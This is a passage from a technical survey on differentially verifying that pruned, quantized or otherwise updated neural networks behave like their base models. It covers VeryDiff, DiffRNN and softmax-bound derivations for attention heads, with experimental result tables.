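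Suppose a verifier has proved that c is never more than 0.01. From m ≥ 0 it can conclude only that m′ ≥ −0.01, so the proof fails. A bound a hundred times tighter gives m′ ≥ −0.0001 and also fails. The bound would have to be zero or negative, meaning that the update never narrows the margin, and few updates meet that condition. The difficulty comes from inputs on which the base model's two highest outputs are nearly tied. If the region has no such inputs because it lies well inside one class, the updated model's own zonotope will often show this without using the difference.

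Teuber and colleagues ran VeryDiff with and without the differential zonotope. Without it, VeryDiff subtracted the two networks' ordinary zonotopes. On digit classifiers whose weights had been pruned and retrained, the differential zonotope raised the number of epsilon-equivalence proofs from 106 to 484. For Top-1 equivalence, it lowered the number from 1,433 to 1,401 on the same classifiers, and from 895 to 885 on classifiers with pruned neurons and no retraining. Computing the differential zonotope takes time that VeryDiff could otherwise spend splitting the input region more finely.

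Teuber and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of differential verification, whatever kind of bounds a tool uses. They support the claim with a sketched argument and these experiments but don't prove it as a theorem. They also assume that the proven bound allows the margin to shrink, which they call likely.

### Using the base model's confidence

Delta-Top-1 equivalence avoids this problem by excluding near-ties. A classifier's confidence is commonly measured as its largest softmax probability. The property requires the two models to choose the same class on every input in the region where the base model's confidence is at least δ, a number from 0.5 up to but not including 1. The updated model may be much less confident in that class.

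High confidence implies a gap between the base model's outputs. Let zᵢ be the output for the class the model chooses. Confidence of at least δ means that

exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)) ≥ δ.

Multiplying out and moving every exp(zᵢ) to the left gives (1 − δ) exp(zᵢ) ≥ δ × (the sum of the other exponentials). Each of these is positive, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them, and for every other class j

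zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(δ / (1 − δ)).

The gap is 0 at δ = 0.5, about 2.2 at 0.9 and about 4.6 at 0.99. VeryDiff uses this gap as a constraint in the linear program, replacing the condition that k is the highest output.

Suppose the base model's outputs for three classes are 6, 1 and 0, which gives a confidence of 0.991, and VeryDiff has proved that the update changes no output by more than 2. In the worst case, the first output falls to 4 and the second rises to 3, so the updated model still chooses the first class. If no output changes by more than ε, the gap between any two outputs narrows by at most 2ε. A bound of 2.29 is therefore enough to guarantee the same class on every input where the base model has a confidence of 0.99.

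The linear program can do better than this calculation because it accounts for dependencies between outputs. If an update raises two outputs by 3 each, the gap between them stays the same, even though neither output is within 2 of its old value.

With more than two classes, the gap condition covers slightly more inputs than the property requires. For five classes and δ = 0.9, the top class can satisfy the condition by leading every other class by 2.2, yet have a confidence of only 0.69. The proof stays sound because VeryDiff still checks every confident input, but one of the extra inputs can cause a false alarm. The excess shrinks as δ rises, and at δ = 0.99 the lowest confidence that satisfies the condition is 0.96. An earlier method by Athavale and others (2024) approximated softmax with 35 linear pieces and had the same worst-case error at every δ. Teuber and colleagues prove that their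 single condition is always more precise.

Delta-Top-1 equivalence can also hold on much larger regions. Earlier equivalence proofs mostly covered small boxes around individual test inputs, partly because pruning always changes some of a network's answers, so Top-1 equivalence is usually false on a large region. Most of those changes should occur at near ties, which delta-Top-1 equivalence ignores. The same choice between properties arises for the next-token predictions of language models.

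The guarantee covers only inputs on which the base model's confidence reaches δ. If the model rarely reaches δ, the property can hold because there is almost nothing to check. Researchers can calibrate a model, meaning they train it so that its confidence matches how often it is right. Teuber and colleagues assume that the base model and its confidence can be trusted.

### What VeryDiff proved

Teuber and colleagues mainly compared VeryDiff with α,β-CROWN, a general verifier that was the fastest tool at the field's 2024 competition. α,β-CROWN analyses one network at a time, so they joined the base and updated models into a single network. They also compared VeryDiff with NeuroDiff. NeuroDiff's code bounds the change in only one output, as ReluDiff's experiments did, so they used this weaker property for that comparison.

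The collision-avoidance networks are the ACAS Xu networks from the previous section, with 5 to 30 per cent of their neurons pruned and ε = 0.05. The digit classifiers have 5 per cent of their neurons pruned, with ε = 1. Each query had a time limit of two minutes, or ten minutes for the jet classifiers. A counterexample is an input on which the two models violate the property. The speedup is the median over queries that both tools solved.

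| Networks | Queries | Compared tool | Certified by VeryDiff | Certified by the other | Counterexamples from VeryDiff | Counterexamples from the other | Median speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 306 | α,β-CROWN | 150 | 121 | 153 | 150 | 15 |
| Digits | 701 | α,β-CROWN | 352 | 175 | 62 | 110 | 517 |
| Jets, delta-Top-1 | 1,600 | α,β-CROWN | 77 | 18 | – | – | 324 |
| Collision avoidance, one output | 338 | NeuroDiff | 169 | 121 | 161 | 79 | 43 |
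| Digits, one output | 1,089 | NeuroDiff | 457 | 410 | 242 | 48 | 4.5 |

VeryDiff certified more queries than the other tool in every row, but the differential zonotope doesn't account for all of this advantage. On the collision-avoidance networks, VeryDiff certified 150 queries with the differential zonotope and 149 without it. These networks have so few inputs that splitting works well in either version, and the advantage over α,β-CROWN must come from other parts of the tool. On the digits, VeryDiff certified 352 queries with the differential zonotope and 23 without it.

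The 517-fold speedup on the digits is probably exaggerated, since α,β-CROWN's settings there reserved 80 per cent of its time for tightening the bounds on individual neurons. The numbers of certified queries don't have this problem.

α,β-CROWN found 110 counterexamples on the digits, and VeryDiff found 62. Teuber and colleagues suspect that its search methods explain the gap. α,β-CROWN actively searches for inputs that break a property. VeryDiff tries the centre of the region and the points at which its zonotopes allow the worst violation.

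Teuber and colleagues left out the 16-bit networks on which ReluDiff and NeuroDiff were first tested. No existing equivalence verifier comes with a proof that accounts for the rounding a computer does when it runs the network. This rounding matters most when the update only rounds the weights slightly.

### The jet classifiers

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN produces far more data than ordinary computers can process, so custom hardware has to select, within strict time limits, which collisions to keep. Small neural networks could eventually help by classifying jets, the sprays of particles from collisions, and pruning makes these networks faster.

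Teuber and colleagues trained four such networks, each with 16 inputs and five classes. Three have two layers of 20, 40 or 80 neurons, and the fourth has four layers of 20. They pruned between 10 and 50 per cent of the neurons and retrained each result for a tenth of a pass through the data or one full pass, which gave 40 updated models. The smallest input regions extend 0.1 standard deviations on either side of each input's average, and the largest extend 3. The confidence thresholds range from 0.5 to 1 − 10⁻⁷.

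VeryDiff found counterexamples for 1,427 of the 1,600 queries, certified 77 and left 96 undecided. Many of the updated models matched the originals poorly. Pruning 30 per cent of the neurons in the four-layer network lowered its accuracy from 75 per cent to about 35, even after retraining, so no verifier could have proved much about it.

α,β-CROWN certified 18 queries, covering ten of the 40 updated models. For seven of these models, VeryDiff proved agreement at a lower threshold, which is a stronger guarantee. For the other three, both tools succeeded only at 1 − 10⁻⁷, where the base model's highest output must exceed the others by at least 16, so the proof covers very few inputs.

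The differential zonotope again accounts for only part of the lead. VeryDiff solved the same 70 queries with and without it. With the differential zonotope, it solved another seven, at thresholds from 0.9 to 0.9999. Without it, VeryDiff solved another three, all at 1 − 10⁻⁷. The differential zonotope also made verification much faster, by up to 677 times on a query at δ = 0.99. On one network with 10 per cent of its neurons pruned, VeryDiff proved agreement at δ = 0.9 in 300 seconds. Without the differential zonotope, it had covered only 19 per cent of the region after ten minutes, despite splitting it four times as often.

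The speedup shrinks as δ approaches 1, because few inputs remain to check and simpler bounds are enough. It should also vanish as δ approaches 0.5, where the required gap falls to zero and the property becomes almost the same as Top-1 equivalence. Teuber and colleagues conjecture that the speedup is greatest at some threshold between 0.5 and 0.9, which is also the range where a guarantee is most useful.

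### Whether general verifiers are enough

In 2020, Paulsen and colleagues found general verifiers inefficient on two networks joined into one, but general verifiers have improved a lot since then. According to Teuber and colleagues, Habeeb and Prabhakar challenged the older view in 2024 with a method built on joined networks. Teuber and colleagues respond that their experiments "conclusively" show an advantage for specialised tools when the two networks have similar weights. They didn't run Habeeb and Prabhakar's method because it relies on joined networks and on α,β-CROWN, which they had tested.

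The results support specialised verifiers for certification, but specialisation alone isn't enough. On the collision-avoidance networks, the general verifier α,β-CROWN certified 121 queries, while NNEquiv and MILPEquiv, two older equivalence verifiers that don't track weight differences, certified 37 and 16. NNEquiv certified none of the digit queries. α,β-CROWN was also the better choice for finding disagreements on the digits. The tests ran it on a single processor thread, although it can use graphics processors, so they don't show how the tools would compare on faster hardware.

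Teuber and colleagues suggest building differential bounds into general verifiers, which would combine tighter bounds on the difference with a better search for counterexamples.

### Larger updates and deeper networks

VeryDiff's advantage shrinks as the weight changes grow. Teuber and colleagues measured this on networks that tell two varieties of rice apart from seven measurements of a grain. They pruned between 10 and 90 per cent of the neurons, sometimes retrained for five passes, and summed the absolute weight differences between the two models. When this total was below 20, the median speedup from the differential zonotope could exceed 100-fold and sometimes 1,000-fold. Above about 100, the gains were much smaller. Heavier pruning, longer retraining and changes to more layers all increase the total.

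The differential zonotope helped less with four hidden layers than with two, on both the jet and the rice classifiers. One reason is that deeper networks have more changed weights. Teuber and colleagues also conjecture that approximation errors accumulate across layers. They suggest that engineers who plan to verify an updated model make the network wider rather than deeper.

### Two inputs to one network

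Differential zonotopes can also compare two runs of the same network on different inputs. Athavale and colleagues do this in TwoSafe, a tool built on VeryDiff's code, to prove global robustness, meaning that no small change to any input in a large region changes the predicted class. Most robustness proofs cover only inputs near one chosen input.

In the difference rule, the weight-change term (W − W′)a′ is zero because both runs use the same weights. The two inputs now differ, so the difference starts as the set of allowed input changes instead of at zero. Each layer then multiplies it by that layer's weights.

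An earlier property required every input close to a confidently classified one to get the same class, even if the network was unsure about the nearby input. Athavale and colleagues found this too strict even for networks that seem secure. Their symmetric version requires the same class only if the network is confident about both inputs, which makes sense if a person reviews the uncertain cases. The gap formula shows how much easier this is to prove. At δ = 0.99, the earlier property can fail if a margin falls from 4.6 to just below zero, while the symmetric version fails only if a margin swings from at least 4.6 to −4.6 or lower.

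Athavale and colleagues report that the previous best method for confidence-based global robustness handled networks with 15 ReLU neurons. TwoSafe handled networks up to 500 neurons wide, networks with six layers of 50 neurons, and inputs of up to 561 values. Their tests included jet classification and recognizing human activities from wearable sensors.

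## Compressed recurrent networks: DiffRNN and products of two variables

ReluDiff, NeuroDiff and VeryDiff compare feed-forward networks with ReLU. *DIFFRNN* (Mohammadinejad, Paulsen and colleagues, 2020) extends differential verification to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one position at a time. These networks use smooth functions in place of ReLU, and the more complex ones also multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. DiffRNN compares each network with a copy whose 32-bit weights have been rounded to 16 bits, the same change used to test ReluDiff.

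### Differences of sigmoid and tanh

A vanilla recurrent network, the simplest kind, keeps a vector of activations called the hidden state and revises it at every position. At position t it computes

a(t) = W h(t − 1) + U x(t) + b, and then h(t) = σ(a(t)),

where x(t) is the input at that position and h(t − 1) is the previous hidden state. The function σ is either the sigmoid, e^z/(1 + e^z), whose values lie between 0 and 1, or tanh, whose values lie between −1 and 1. After the last position, an affine map turns the hidden state into the output. A network that reads ten positions therefore resembles a feed-forward network with ten layers that all share the same weights.

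The difference rule needs one extra term, for the new input. With differences again meaning the updated value minus the base value, and d_h(t − 1) as the difference between the previous hidden states, the difference in a(t) is

W′ d_h(t − 1) + (W′ − W) h(t − 1) + (U′ − U) x(t),

plus any change in the bias.

For the smooth step, DiffRNN has to bound σ(x + d) − σ(x), where x is the base neuron's input and d is the difference before σ. This expression increases with d, so its maximum occurs at the upper limit of d and its minimum at the lower limit, leaving only x to vary. For a fixed positive d, the expression peaks at x = −d/2, where x and x + d are equally far on either side of zero, where σ is steepest, and it falls towards zero in both directions. The maximum is therefore at −d/2 if the range of x includes that point, and otherwise at the end of the range closest to it. The minimum is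 at one of the two ends. For a negative d, the expression has a dip at −d/2 instead of a peak. The combinations give twelve cases, each with a formula, so the tool doesn't have to search for the bounds while it runs.

Suppose x lies between −2 and 2 and d between 0 and 0.1. Adding d to x then raises the sigmoid's output by 0 to 0.025, while subtracting the separate intervals for the two outputs gives a range of −0.76 to 0.77. If x lies between 4 and 6, where the sigmoid is almost flat, adding d raises the output by at most 0.0017.

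The sigmoid's slope never exceeds one quarter, so it shrinks every difference at least fourfold. The slope of tanh reaches 1, so tanh may not shrink a difference at all. Unlike ReLU, neither function has straight pieces. DiffRNN stores each difference as a plain interval, which discards how the difference depends on the inputs. NeuroDiff's sloping lines keep part of that dependence for ReLU. DiffRNN doesn't split the input region, so it returns "unknown" if the final interval is wider than the tolerance ε.

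Mohammadinejad and colleagues compared DiffRNN with POPQORN, a verifier for single recurrent networks, by running POPQORN on the two networks joined into one. In their small worked example, with two hidden neurons, two positions and weights rounded to whole numbers, POPQORN bounds the output difference between −1.91 and 1.93, and DiffRNN bounds it between −0.34 and 0.54. For two identical networks, POPQORN couldn't prove that the outputs differ by less than ε for any ε smaller than 2, while DiffRNN proved it for any positive ε.

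### Differences of gated products

Vanilla networks have difficulty learning links between distant positions. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a second vector, the cell state c, and controls it with gates. A gate is a sigmoid output between 0 and 1 that multiplies another quantity entry by entry. At each position, the network computes a forget gate f, an input gate i, an output gate o and a candidate value g, which uses tanh. Each comes from its own affine map of the input and the previous hidden state. The network then computes

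c(t) = f(t) c(t − 1) + i(t) g(t)

h(t) = o(t) tanh(c(t)).

The change in one entry of c(t) depends on eight quantities. They are the inputs to f, i and g and the old cell state, each with a base value and a difference. DiffRNN reduces the problem by bounding the two products separately, which leaves four variables in each. For the first product, let x be the forget gate's input and y the old cell state in the base model, and let p and q be their differences. The tool has to bound

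σ(x + p)(y + q) − σ(x) y = (σ(x + p) − σ(x)) y + σ(x + p) q.

The right-hand side is the change in the gate times the old value, plus the new gate times the change in the value. Since σ(x + p) is always positive, the result increases with q. DiffRNN can therefore fix q at its upper limit to find the maximum and at its lower limit to find the minimum, which leaves three variables. The same step works for the products with tanh.

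For example, suppose the base gate lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the update raises it by at most 0.01, while the old cell state lies between −2 and 2 and changes by at most 0.01 in either direction. The first term is then at most 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 in size and the second at most 0.61 × 0.01 = 0.0061, so the product changes by at most 0.0261. Subtracting separate bounds on the two products gives a bound of 2.43, about 93 times as large. As with the difference rule, a wider range loosens the bound, which would be 0.2061 if the cell state lay between −20 and 20.

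No simple formula gives the extremes over three variables, so DiffRNN searches for them with differential evolution, a method that keeps a pool of candidate points and combines them to find better ones. This search can miss the true maximum, which would make a bound based on it unsound. DiffRNN therefore checks each bound with dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas over the real numbers. If dReal finds that no point in the box exceeds the bound, the bound is proven. Otherwise DiffRNN raises the bound by 0.01 and checks again. dReal allows for a small numerical error when it reports that a point exceeds the bound, so some of these reports are false, but a false report only loosens the bound.

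The result is sound but not exact. The two products in c(t) may reach their maxima at different inputs, so adding the maxima can overstate the change. The search also treats x, y, p and q as independent, although they all depend on the same sequence.

### Planes for each network's own values

The weight-change terms multiply the base model's hidden state, so DiffRNN also needs bounds on each network's values, which it takes from POPQORN. For a product such as σ(x) tanh(y), POPQORN uses gradient descent to find a plane αx + βy + γ that lies above the surface everywhere in the box, and another that lies below it. Unlike plain intervals, these planes preserve some of the dependence on x and y.

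A plane can't approximate a product closely. If a gate s and a value y both range from 0 to 1, their product is 0 at three corners of the square and 1 at (1, 1). An upper plane must be at least 0 at (0, 0) and at least 1 at (1, 1), so it is at least 0.5 in the middle. A lower plane must be at most 0 at (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it is at most 0 in the middle. The product there is 0.25, and planes can't bound it more tightly than 0 to 0.5. Zonotopes and sloping lines can represent a stable ReLU neuron exactly, but they lose precision on a product wherever both factors vary.

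Gradient descent works with rounded numbers and can return a plane that cuts slightly through the surface, so Mohammadinejad and colleagues also checked POPQORN's planes with dReal for their comparison. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes a way to repair such a plane without a general solver. The method fits the plane with a linear program over sampled points, so the plane may still be on the wrong side of the surface between them. It then uses the partial derivatives of the gap between surface and plane to find where the plane is furthest on the wrong side, and shifts the plane by that amount. *STR-Cert* (2024) adopts the same planes for LSTM layers in systems that read text in images. *LinSyn* (2022) generates linear bounds for arbitrary activation functions. On LSTMs, it roughly matched POPQORN, which was designed for them, in both certified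 robustness and running time.

### What DiffRNN proved

The networks classify either MNIST digits or the smartphone activity data on which ReluDiff was tested. A recurrent network reads its input in equal slices, so one with four positions receives 196 of an image's 784 pixels at a time. For each of 100 test inputs, either every input number could vary by 1 per cent of its range, or three randomly chosen numbers could take any value. Each problem ran on a laptop with a 30-minute time limit. In each pair of numbers below, DiffRNN comes first and POPQORN second. The times are for the regions in which every input number varies.

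| Network | Data | Positions × units | ε | Proved of 100, all inputs vary | Proved of 100, three inputs free | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Digits | 4 × 128 | 1 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 54 | 563 / 1,149 |
| Vanilla | Digits | 7 × 32 | 1 | 57 / 0 | 100 / 15 | 75 / 136 |
| Vanilla | Digits | 14 × 8 | 1 | 50 / 15 | 95 / 57 | 14 / 24 |
| Vanilla | Activity | 3 × 32 | 2 | 100 / 60 | 100 / 99 | 28 / 59 |
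| Vanilla | Activity | 3 × 128 | 2 | 100 / 74 | 100 / 98 | 425 / 849 |
| Vanilla | Activity | 11 × 8 | 2 | 100 / 62 | 98 / 85 | 12 / 18 |
| LSTM | Activity | 3 × 32 | 0.1 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 15,513 / 16,020 |
| LSTM | Activity | 3 × 64 | 0.1 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 23,603 / 18,829 |
| LSTM | Activity | 11 × 8 | 0.1 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 34,766 / 35,519 |

The paper labels the LSTM times as averages per problem, but the shortest is more than four hours, far above the time limit. They may be totals for 100 problems, in which case DiffRNN took about two and a half to six minutes per problem.

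DiffRNN also proved 1,191 of 1,200 problems on feed-forward networks with sigmoid or tanh, against 506 for CROWN, a verifier for single feed-forward networks. It proved all 100 problems on a sigmoid network with four layers of 1,024 units when every pixel could change by about 2.5 grey levels. ReluDiff had proved only 22 of 100 on a ReLU network of that size, with changes of up to 3 levels and the same ε. The sigmoid's gentle slope probably explains much of this result, since it damps the difference at every layer. Across all the networks, the paper's tables add up to 2,891 proofs out of 3,000, although its text gives 2,887.

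On the digits, the number of proofs fell from 100 to 57 to 50 as the sequence grew from 4 to 7 to 14 positions, even though the networks became much smaller. Each position widens the interval it receives and passes it to the next. An LSTM's cell state can also grow, but by at most 1 per position because the gates and the candidate value are all less than 1 in size. A change in the forget gate is then multiplied by a larger number.

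Neither tool proved anything about LSTMs that read the digits in 4, 7 or 14 positions. Mohammadinejad and colleagues report that the difference intervals became loose after two positions, and dReal struggled with the larger boxes that resulted. POPQORN finished faster, but couldn't prove that the outputs differ by less than 20, the full width of the usual range of such scores. Sequence length alone can't explain the failures, because DiffRNN handled an LSTM with 11 positions on the activity data. According to the paper, DiffRNN can handle recurrent networks with one layer and up to 20 positions.

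### Work since DiffRNN

DiffRNN appears to have no successor that compares two recurrent or gated networks. The closest later work compares either two feed-forward networks with smooth functions or two runs of one recurrent network.

Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026), in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, compare a network with a copy that can run on encrypted data. The encryption allows only addition, multiplication and moving numbers around, so the copy uses polynomials in place of activation functions such as GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that is common in transformers. Both networks have the same weights, so their outputs differ only because of this replacement. A polynomial approximates GELU closely only within a chosen interval and diverges rapidly outside it. Engineers usually choose the interval from sample data, but on one photo classifier, slight rotations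 and noise caused 46.7 per cent of test images to produce values outside it. Kern and colleagues instead prove a range for every neuron, and bound the output difference by extending the differential zonotopes of VeryDiff. Their method covers fully connected and convolutional layers, which don't multiply two varying quantities.

Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, address the accumulation of error over positions. They study Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, and bound the gap between two runs of one cell on different inputs. A cell replaces its state h by a weighted average, A h + (1 − A) c, where both the weight A and the target c depend on the input. The weight is A = exp(−λΔ), where λ is a fixed decay rate and Δ is a step size that the model computes at each position. Suppose that the step sizes in the two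 runs differ by at most a factor e^ρ at every position, that the targets differ by at most η, and that the targets of the second run are at most M in size. If both runs start from the same state, no larger than M, the gap between them never exceeds

η + 2M(e^ρ − 1),

however long the sequence. The error that each position adds is at most 1 − A times this bound, and the same step shrinks the old error to A times its size. The total therefore can't grow past the bound. With M = 1, η = 0 and ρ = 0.1, the gap stays below 0.22 at any length.

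An LSTM computes its forget and input gates separately, so they need not have this balance. The theorem holds whatever makes the step sizes and targets differ, so it could in principle cover a weight change that leaves λ unchanged, but Humphries and Midgley apply it only to changed inputs. For whole Mamba blocks, their bounds are more than 100,000 times the largest changes that attacks found.

### From gates to attention

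An attention head multiplies queries by keys to get its scores, then multiplies the resulting weights by values. DiffRNN's rewriting of gate products applies to both steps, since it holds for any product. Softmax weights are positive, like gates, so a verifier can again fix the change in the value at one of its limits. This doesn't work for scores, because a query entry can be negative, and a larger key entry then lowers the score. The methods for bounding smooth functions also apply to attention. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) uses one verifier for both small LSTMs and small vision transformers, which apply attention to pieces of an image, but it analyses one network at a time.

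Errors also accumulate over positions, but differently in LSTMs and attention. An LSTM passes its error from one position to the next, so early errors go through many products in a row. Attention adds up contributions from all the tokens it reads in a single step, so its error can grow with the number of tokens even in one layer.

Attention also involves many more products. DiffRNN's LSTM with 32 units and three positions has 288 gated products, and the tool searches for the extremes of each one separately, over three variables. An attention head with 100 tokens and queries of 64 entries computes up to 10,000 scores, each a sum of 64 products. Bounding each product separately would take up to 640,000 searches and would ignore any cancellation within the sums. Bounding a whole score at once would involve hundreds of variables.

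An LSTM has no operation like softmax. Each LSTM gate depends on a single number, so DiffRNN can bound how much the gate's value differs between the two networks by using the range of that number and the range of its difference between them. With softmax, raising one token's score lowers the weights of all the others.

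## One attention head after a small weight change

DiffRNN's rewriting of gated products applies to both multiplications in an attention head, but the softmax between them needs a separate bound.

### From the weight change to the output change

Take one token that reads n tokens. In the base model, let q be its query, k₁ to kₙ the keys, v₁ to vₙ the values and p₁ to pₙ the attention weights. The score of token i is q·kᵢ/√d, where d is the number of entries in the query, and the output is the sum of all pᵢvᵢ. A prime marks the same quantity in the updated model, and a difference again means the updated value minus the base value. The output then changes by

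Σ (pᵢ′ − pᵢ) vᵢ′ + Σ pᵢ (vᵢ′ − vᵢ).

This is exact, since the two sums share the term Σ pᵢvᵢ′, which cancels. The first sum arises because the updated head attends to different tokens, and the second because it reads different values from them. Each score changes by

[(q′ − q)·kᵢ′ + q·(kᵢ′ − kᵢ)] / √d.

Every product in these formulas pairs a change with a quantity that may be large. The changes in queries, keys and values come from the difference rule for affine maps. For the query, it gives

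q′ − q = (Q′ − Q) x′ + Q (x′ − x),

where x is the vector of the token that reads. In the first layer, both models receive the same x unless the update also altered the embedding table, so only the weight change times x remains.

The weight changes Q′ − Q, K′ − K and V′ − V are fixed numbers that a verifier can compute from the two models. The token vectors, the base model's query, and the updated model's keys and values vary with the input, so the verifier uses their ranges over the whole input region. The weights pᵢ need no range because they are positive and add up to one, so the second sum is never larger than the largest change in a single value.

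### Bounding the softmax step

Suppose the update changes each score by at most h. Then the total variation distance between the old and new attention weights, which is half the sum of all |pᵢ′ − pᵢ|, is at most tanh(h/2). This distance equals the largest change in the total attention weight of any group of tokens.

To prove this, let P be the total weight of any group of tokens in the base model. Its odds, P/(1 − P), equal the sum of exp(score) over the group divided by the same sum over the other tokens. The update multiplies each exponential by a factor between e^(−h) and e^h, so it multiplies the odds by at most e^(2h). If u is the logarithm of the odds, then P = σ(u), where σ is the sigmoid, and the updated weight is at most σ(u + 2h). As in the previous section, the gap between σ(u + 2h) and σ(u) is widest at u = −h, where it equals σ(h) − σ(−h) = tanh(h/2).

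*Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures* (Cohen and Fausti, 2023) proves a more general theorem and shows that its bound is attainable. Applied to softmax, the theorem bounds the total variation distance by tanh(r/4), where r is the largest score change minus the smallest. Since r is at most 2h, the bound with h follows. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves a simpler bound, r/4. The two bounds are almost equal for small changes, but when r is greater than 4, r/4 exceeds 1, the maximum possible total variation distance.

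The bound with r can be much tighter than the bound with h, because adding the same number to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged. Suppose the query has a single entry, which increases by 0.05, and every key is fixed and lies between 9 and 10. Each score can change by up to 0.5, so the bound with h is 0.245. But the score changes lie between 0.45 and 0.5, so r is 0.05 and the bound with r is 0.0125.

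Both bounds hold for any number of tokens, unlike a verifier's result when it bounds each weight alone and adds the results. With 100 tokens, scores between −1 and 1 in both models, and h = 0.1, a single weight can change by at most about 0.012. If every value lies between −1 and 1, adding 100 such changes allows the output to move by 1.19. The changes in the weights must add up to zero, however, so the first sum in the output formula is at most

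tanh(h/2) × (the largest updated value − the smallest),

which is 0.10 here.

A verifier can tighten this bound further by using the base model's attention weights. Cohen and Fausti's proof contains a bound that depends on how much weight a group holds. If one token always has at least 99 per cent of the weight in the base model and h is 0.1, the distance is at most 0.0022 instead of 0.05. The bound is smaller because softmax is nearly flat there, like a sigmoid when its input is far from zero.

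### Two tokens with values 1 and −1

Suppose a head reads two tokens with values 1 and −1. Suppose also that the attention scores a₁ and a₂ lie between −1 and 1 in both models, and that the update changes each score by at most 0.1 without changing the values. The head's output is the difference between the attention weights, p₁ − p₂, which equals tanh((a₁ − a₂)/2). Since a₁ − a₂ lies between −2 and 2, each model's output lies between −0.76 and 0.76. These ranges are exact, but subtracting them only shows that the two outputs differ by at most 1.52.

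The differential bound is 2 × tanh(0.05), or about 0.10, and is about fifteen times tighter. It is exact, because the output rises from about −0.05 to about 0.05 when a₁ − a₂ is −0.1 in the base model and 0.1 in the updated one. If the update also changed each value by up to 0.01, and the updated values stayed between −1 and 1, the second sum would add at most 0.01.

### When queries and keys vary

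The example takes h as given, but a verifier has to derive it from the products of the query and keys. Suppose the query and both keys are single numbers between −1 and 1 in both models, and the update changes each by at most 0.05. The score formula then gives h = 0.05 × 1 + 1 × 0.05 = 0.1, so the bound on the output is again 0.10.

The bound is no longer exact, because it combines the steepest softmax with the largest score change, and no input produces both. The largest true difference is about 0.059, for instance when the query rises from 0.37 to 0.42 and the keys move from 0.95 and −0.95 to 1 and −1. The softmax is steepest where the two scores are equal, which happens only when the query is zero or the two keys are equal. In either case, one of the two terms in the score change has almost no effect on the gap between the scores.

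Real heads add up many such products. With 64 entries per query, as in OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 small, the same ranges and changes give h = 64 × 0.1 / √64 = 0.8. The bound on the output rises to 0.76, although no single entry changes by more than before. The outputs of any two heads with these values differ by at most 2, so the bound is still informative, but only weakly.

Larger activations loosen the output bound faster in an attention head than in a ReLU network. If the token vectors double in size while the weight change stays the same, the queries, the keys and their changes all double. The score change therefore quadruples, to 3.2 in this example, and the output bound reaches 1.84 even if the values stay between −1 and 1. In the affine difference rule, doubling the activations only doubles the weight-change term.

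Some of this slack comes from treating the 64 entries as independent. The same token vector determines all the entries of a key, so they can't all take their worst-case values at once. Symbolic bounds such as zonotopes keep part of this dependence, as they do for ReLU neurons.

### Why the activations need bounds first

A function is Lipschitz if there is a constant L such that changing the input by any amount changes the output by at most L times that amount. For a feed-forward ReLU network, the product of the norms of its weight matrices is such a constant for all inputs. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product attention has no such constant.

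Their proof examines how fast a token's output changes with the token itself. When tokens are single numbers, this rate is the sum of the token's own attention weight, a multiple of the variance of all the tokens (with the attention weights as probabilities), and a term proportional to the token itself. If the token is zero, the last term disappears and all the token's scores are zero, so its attention weights are equal. Spreading the other tokens further apart then increases the variance, and with it the rate, without limit.

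Suppose a token attends to itself and two others, at c and −c, and the query, key and value weights are all 1. When the token is 0, the output is 0. When the token is 0.01 and c is 10, the scores of the other two are 0.1 and −0.1, and the output is 0.67. When c is 100, those scores are 1 and −1, and the output is 57.5. The same change in the input has an effect 86 times as large because c is ten times as large.

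A small weight change can also change the output a lot. Suppose the token is 1, c is 100 and the query weight is 0, so the head attends equally to every token and outputs 0.33. Raising the query weight to 0.01 raises the output to 57.6. To bound the change in an attention head's output, a verifier therefore needs a range for the activations as well as the size of the weight change.

Kim and colleagues note that dot-product attention is Lipschitz when its inputs are bounded, with a constant that depends on the bound. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a 2026 review, reports bounds on this constant that hold within a ball of inputs and grow with sequence length and input size. Kim and colleagues also propose a form of attention with scores based on the squared distance between query and key. If queries and keys share one weight matrix, this attention has a Lipschitz constant that holds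 for all inputs. When changes are measured by their largest entry, the constant grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of tokens. Because the architecture is different, this result doesn't help verify an existing standard transformer. For that, a verifier must first bound each model's activations, and in deeper layers, layer normalization strongly affects how tight those bounds are.

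### Exact softmax bounds from score intervals

Verifiers for single transformers supply these ranges. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) extended linear bound propagation, which bounds each value between two linear functions of the inputs, to attention. It bounds in turn the products of queries and keys, the exponentials, their sum, the division and the weighted sum of values, and each step loosens the bounds. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) attributes frequent false alarms to this kind of over-approximation and tries to reduce them on transformers that classify sentiment.

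*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) gives exact bounds for the softmax step. Suppose a verifier has an interval for each score and a fixed coefficient for each token, such as its value, and must find the smallest possible softmax-weighted average of the coefficients. If all scores but one stay fixed, the average either always rises or always falls as the remaining score grows, so the minimum occurs when every score is at an end of its interval.

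For K tokens, this leaves 2^K combinations, which is too many to try. But the tokens with the smallest coefficients should have the highest possible scores and the others the lowest, so after sorting the coefficients, there are only K + 1 candidates, one for each possible cut-off point. With coefficients −1, 0 and 1 and scores between −1 and 1, the four candidates give 0, −0.68, −0.40 and 0, so the minimum is −0.68. The computation takes time proportional to K log K.

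No bound that uses only the score intervals and the coefficients can be tighter. Rezazadeh and Davoodi added this step to CROWN, a standard tool for linear bound propagation, and tested it on small image classifiers that apply attention to image patches. In the table, "change per pixel" is the most that any pixel's value may change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.03 is about 8 of 255 grey levels.

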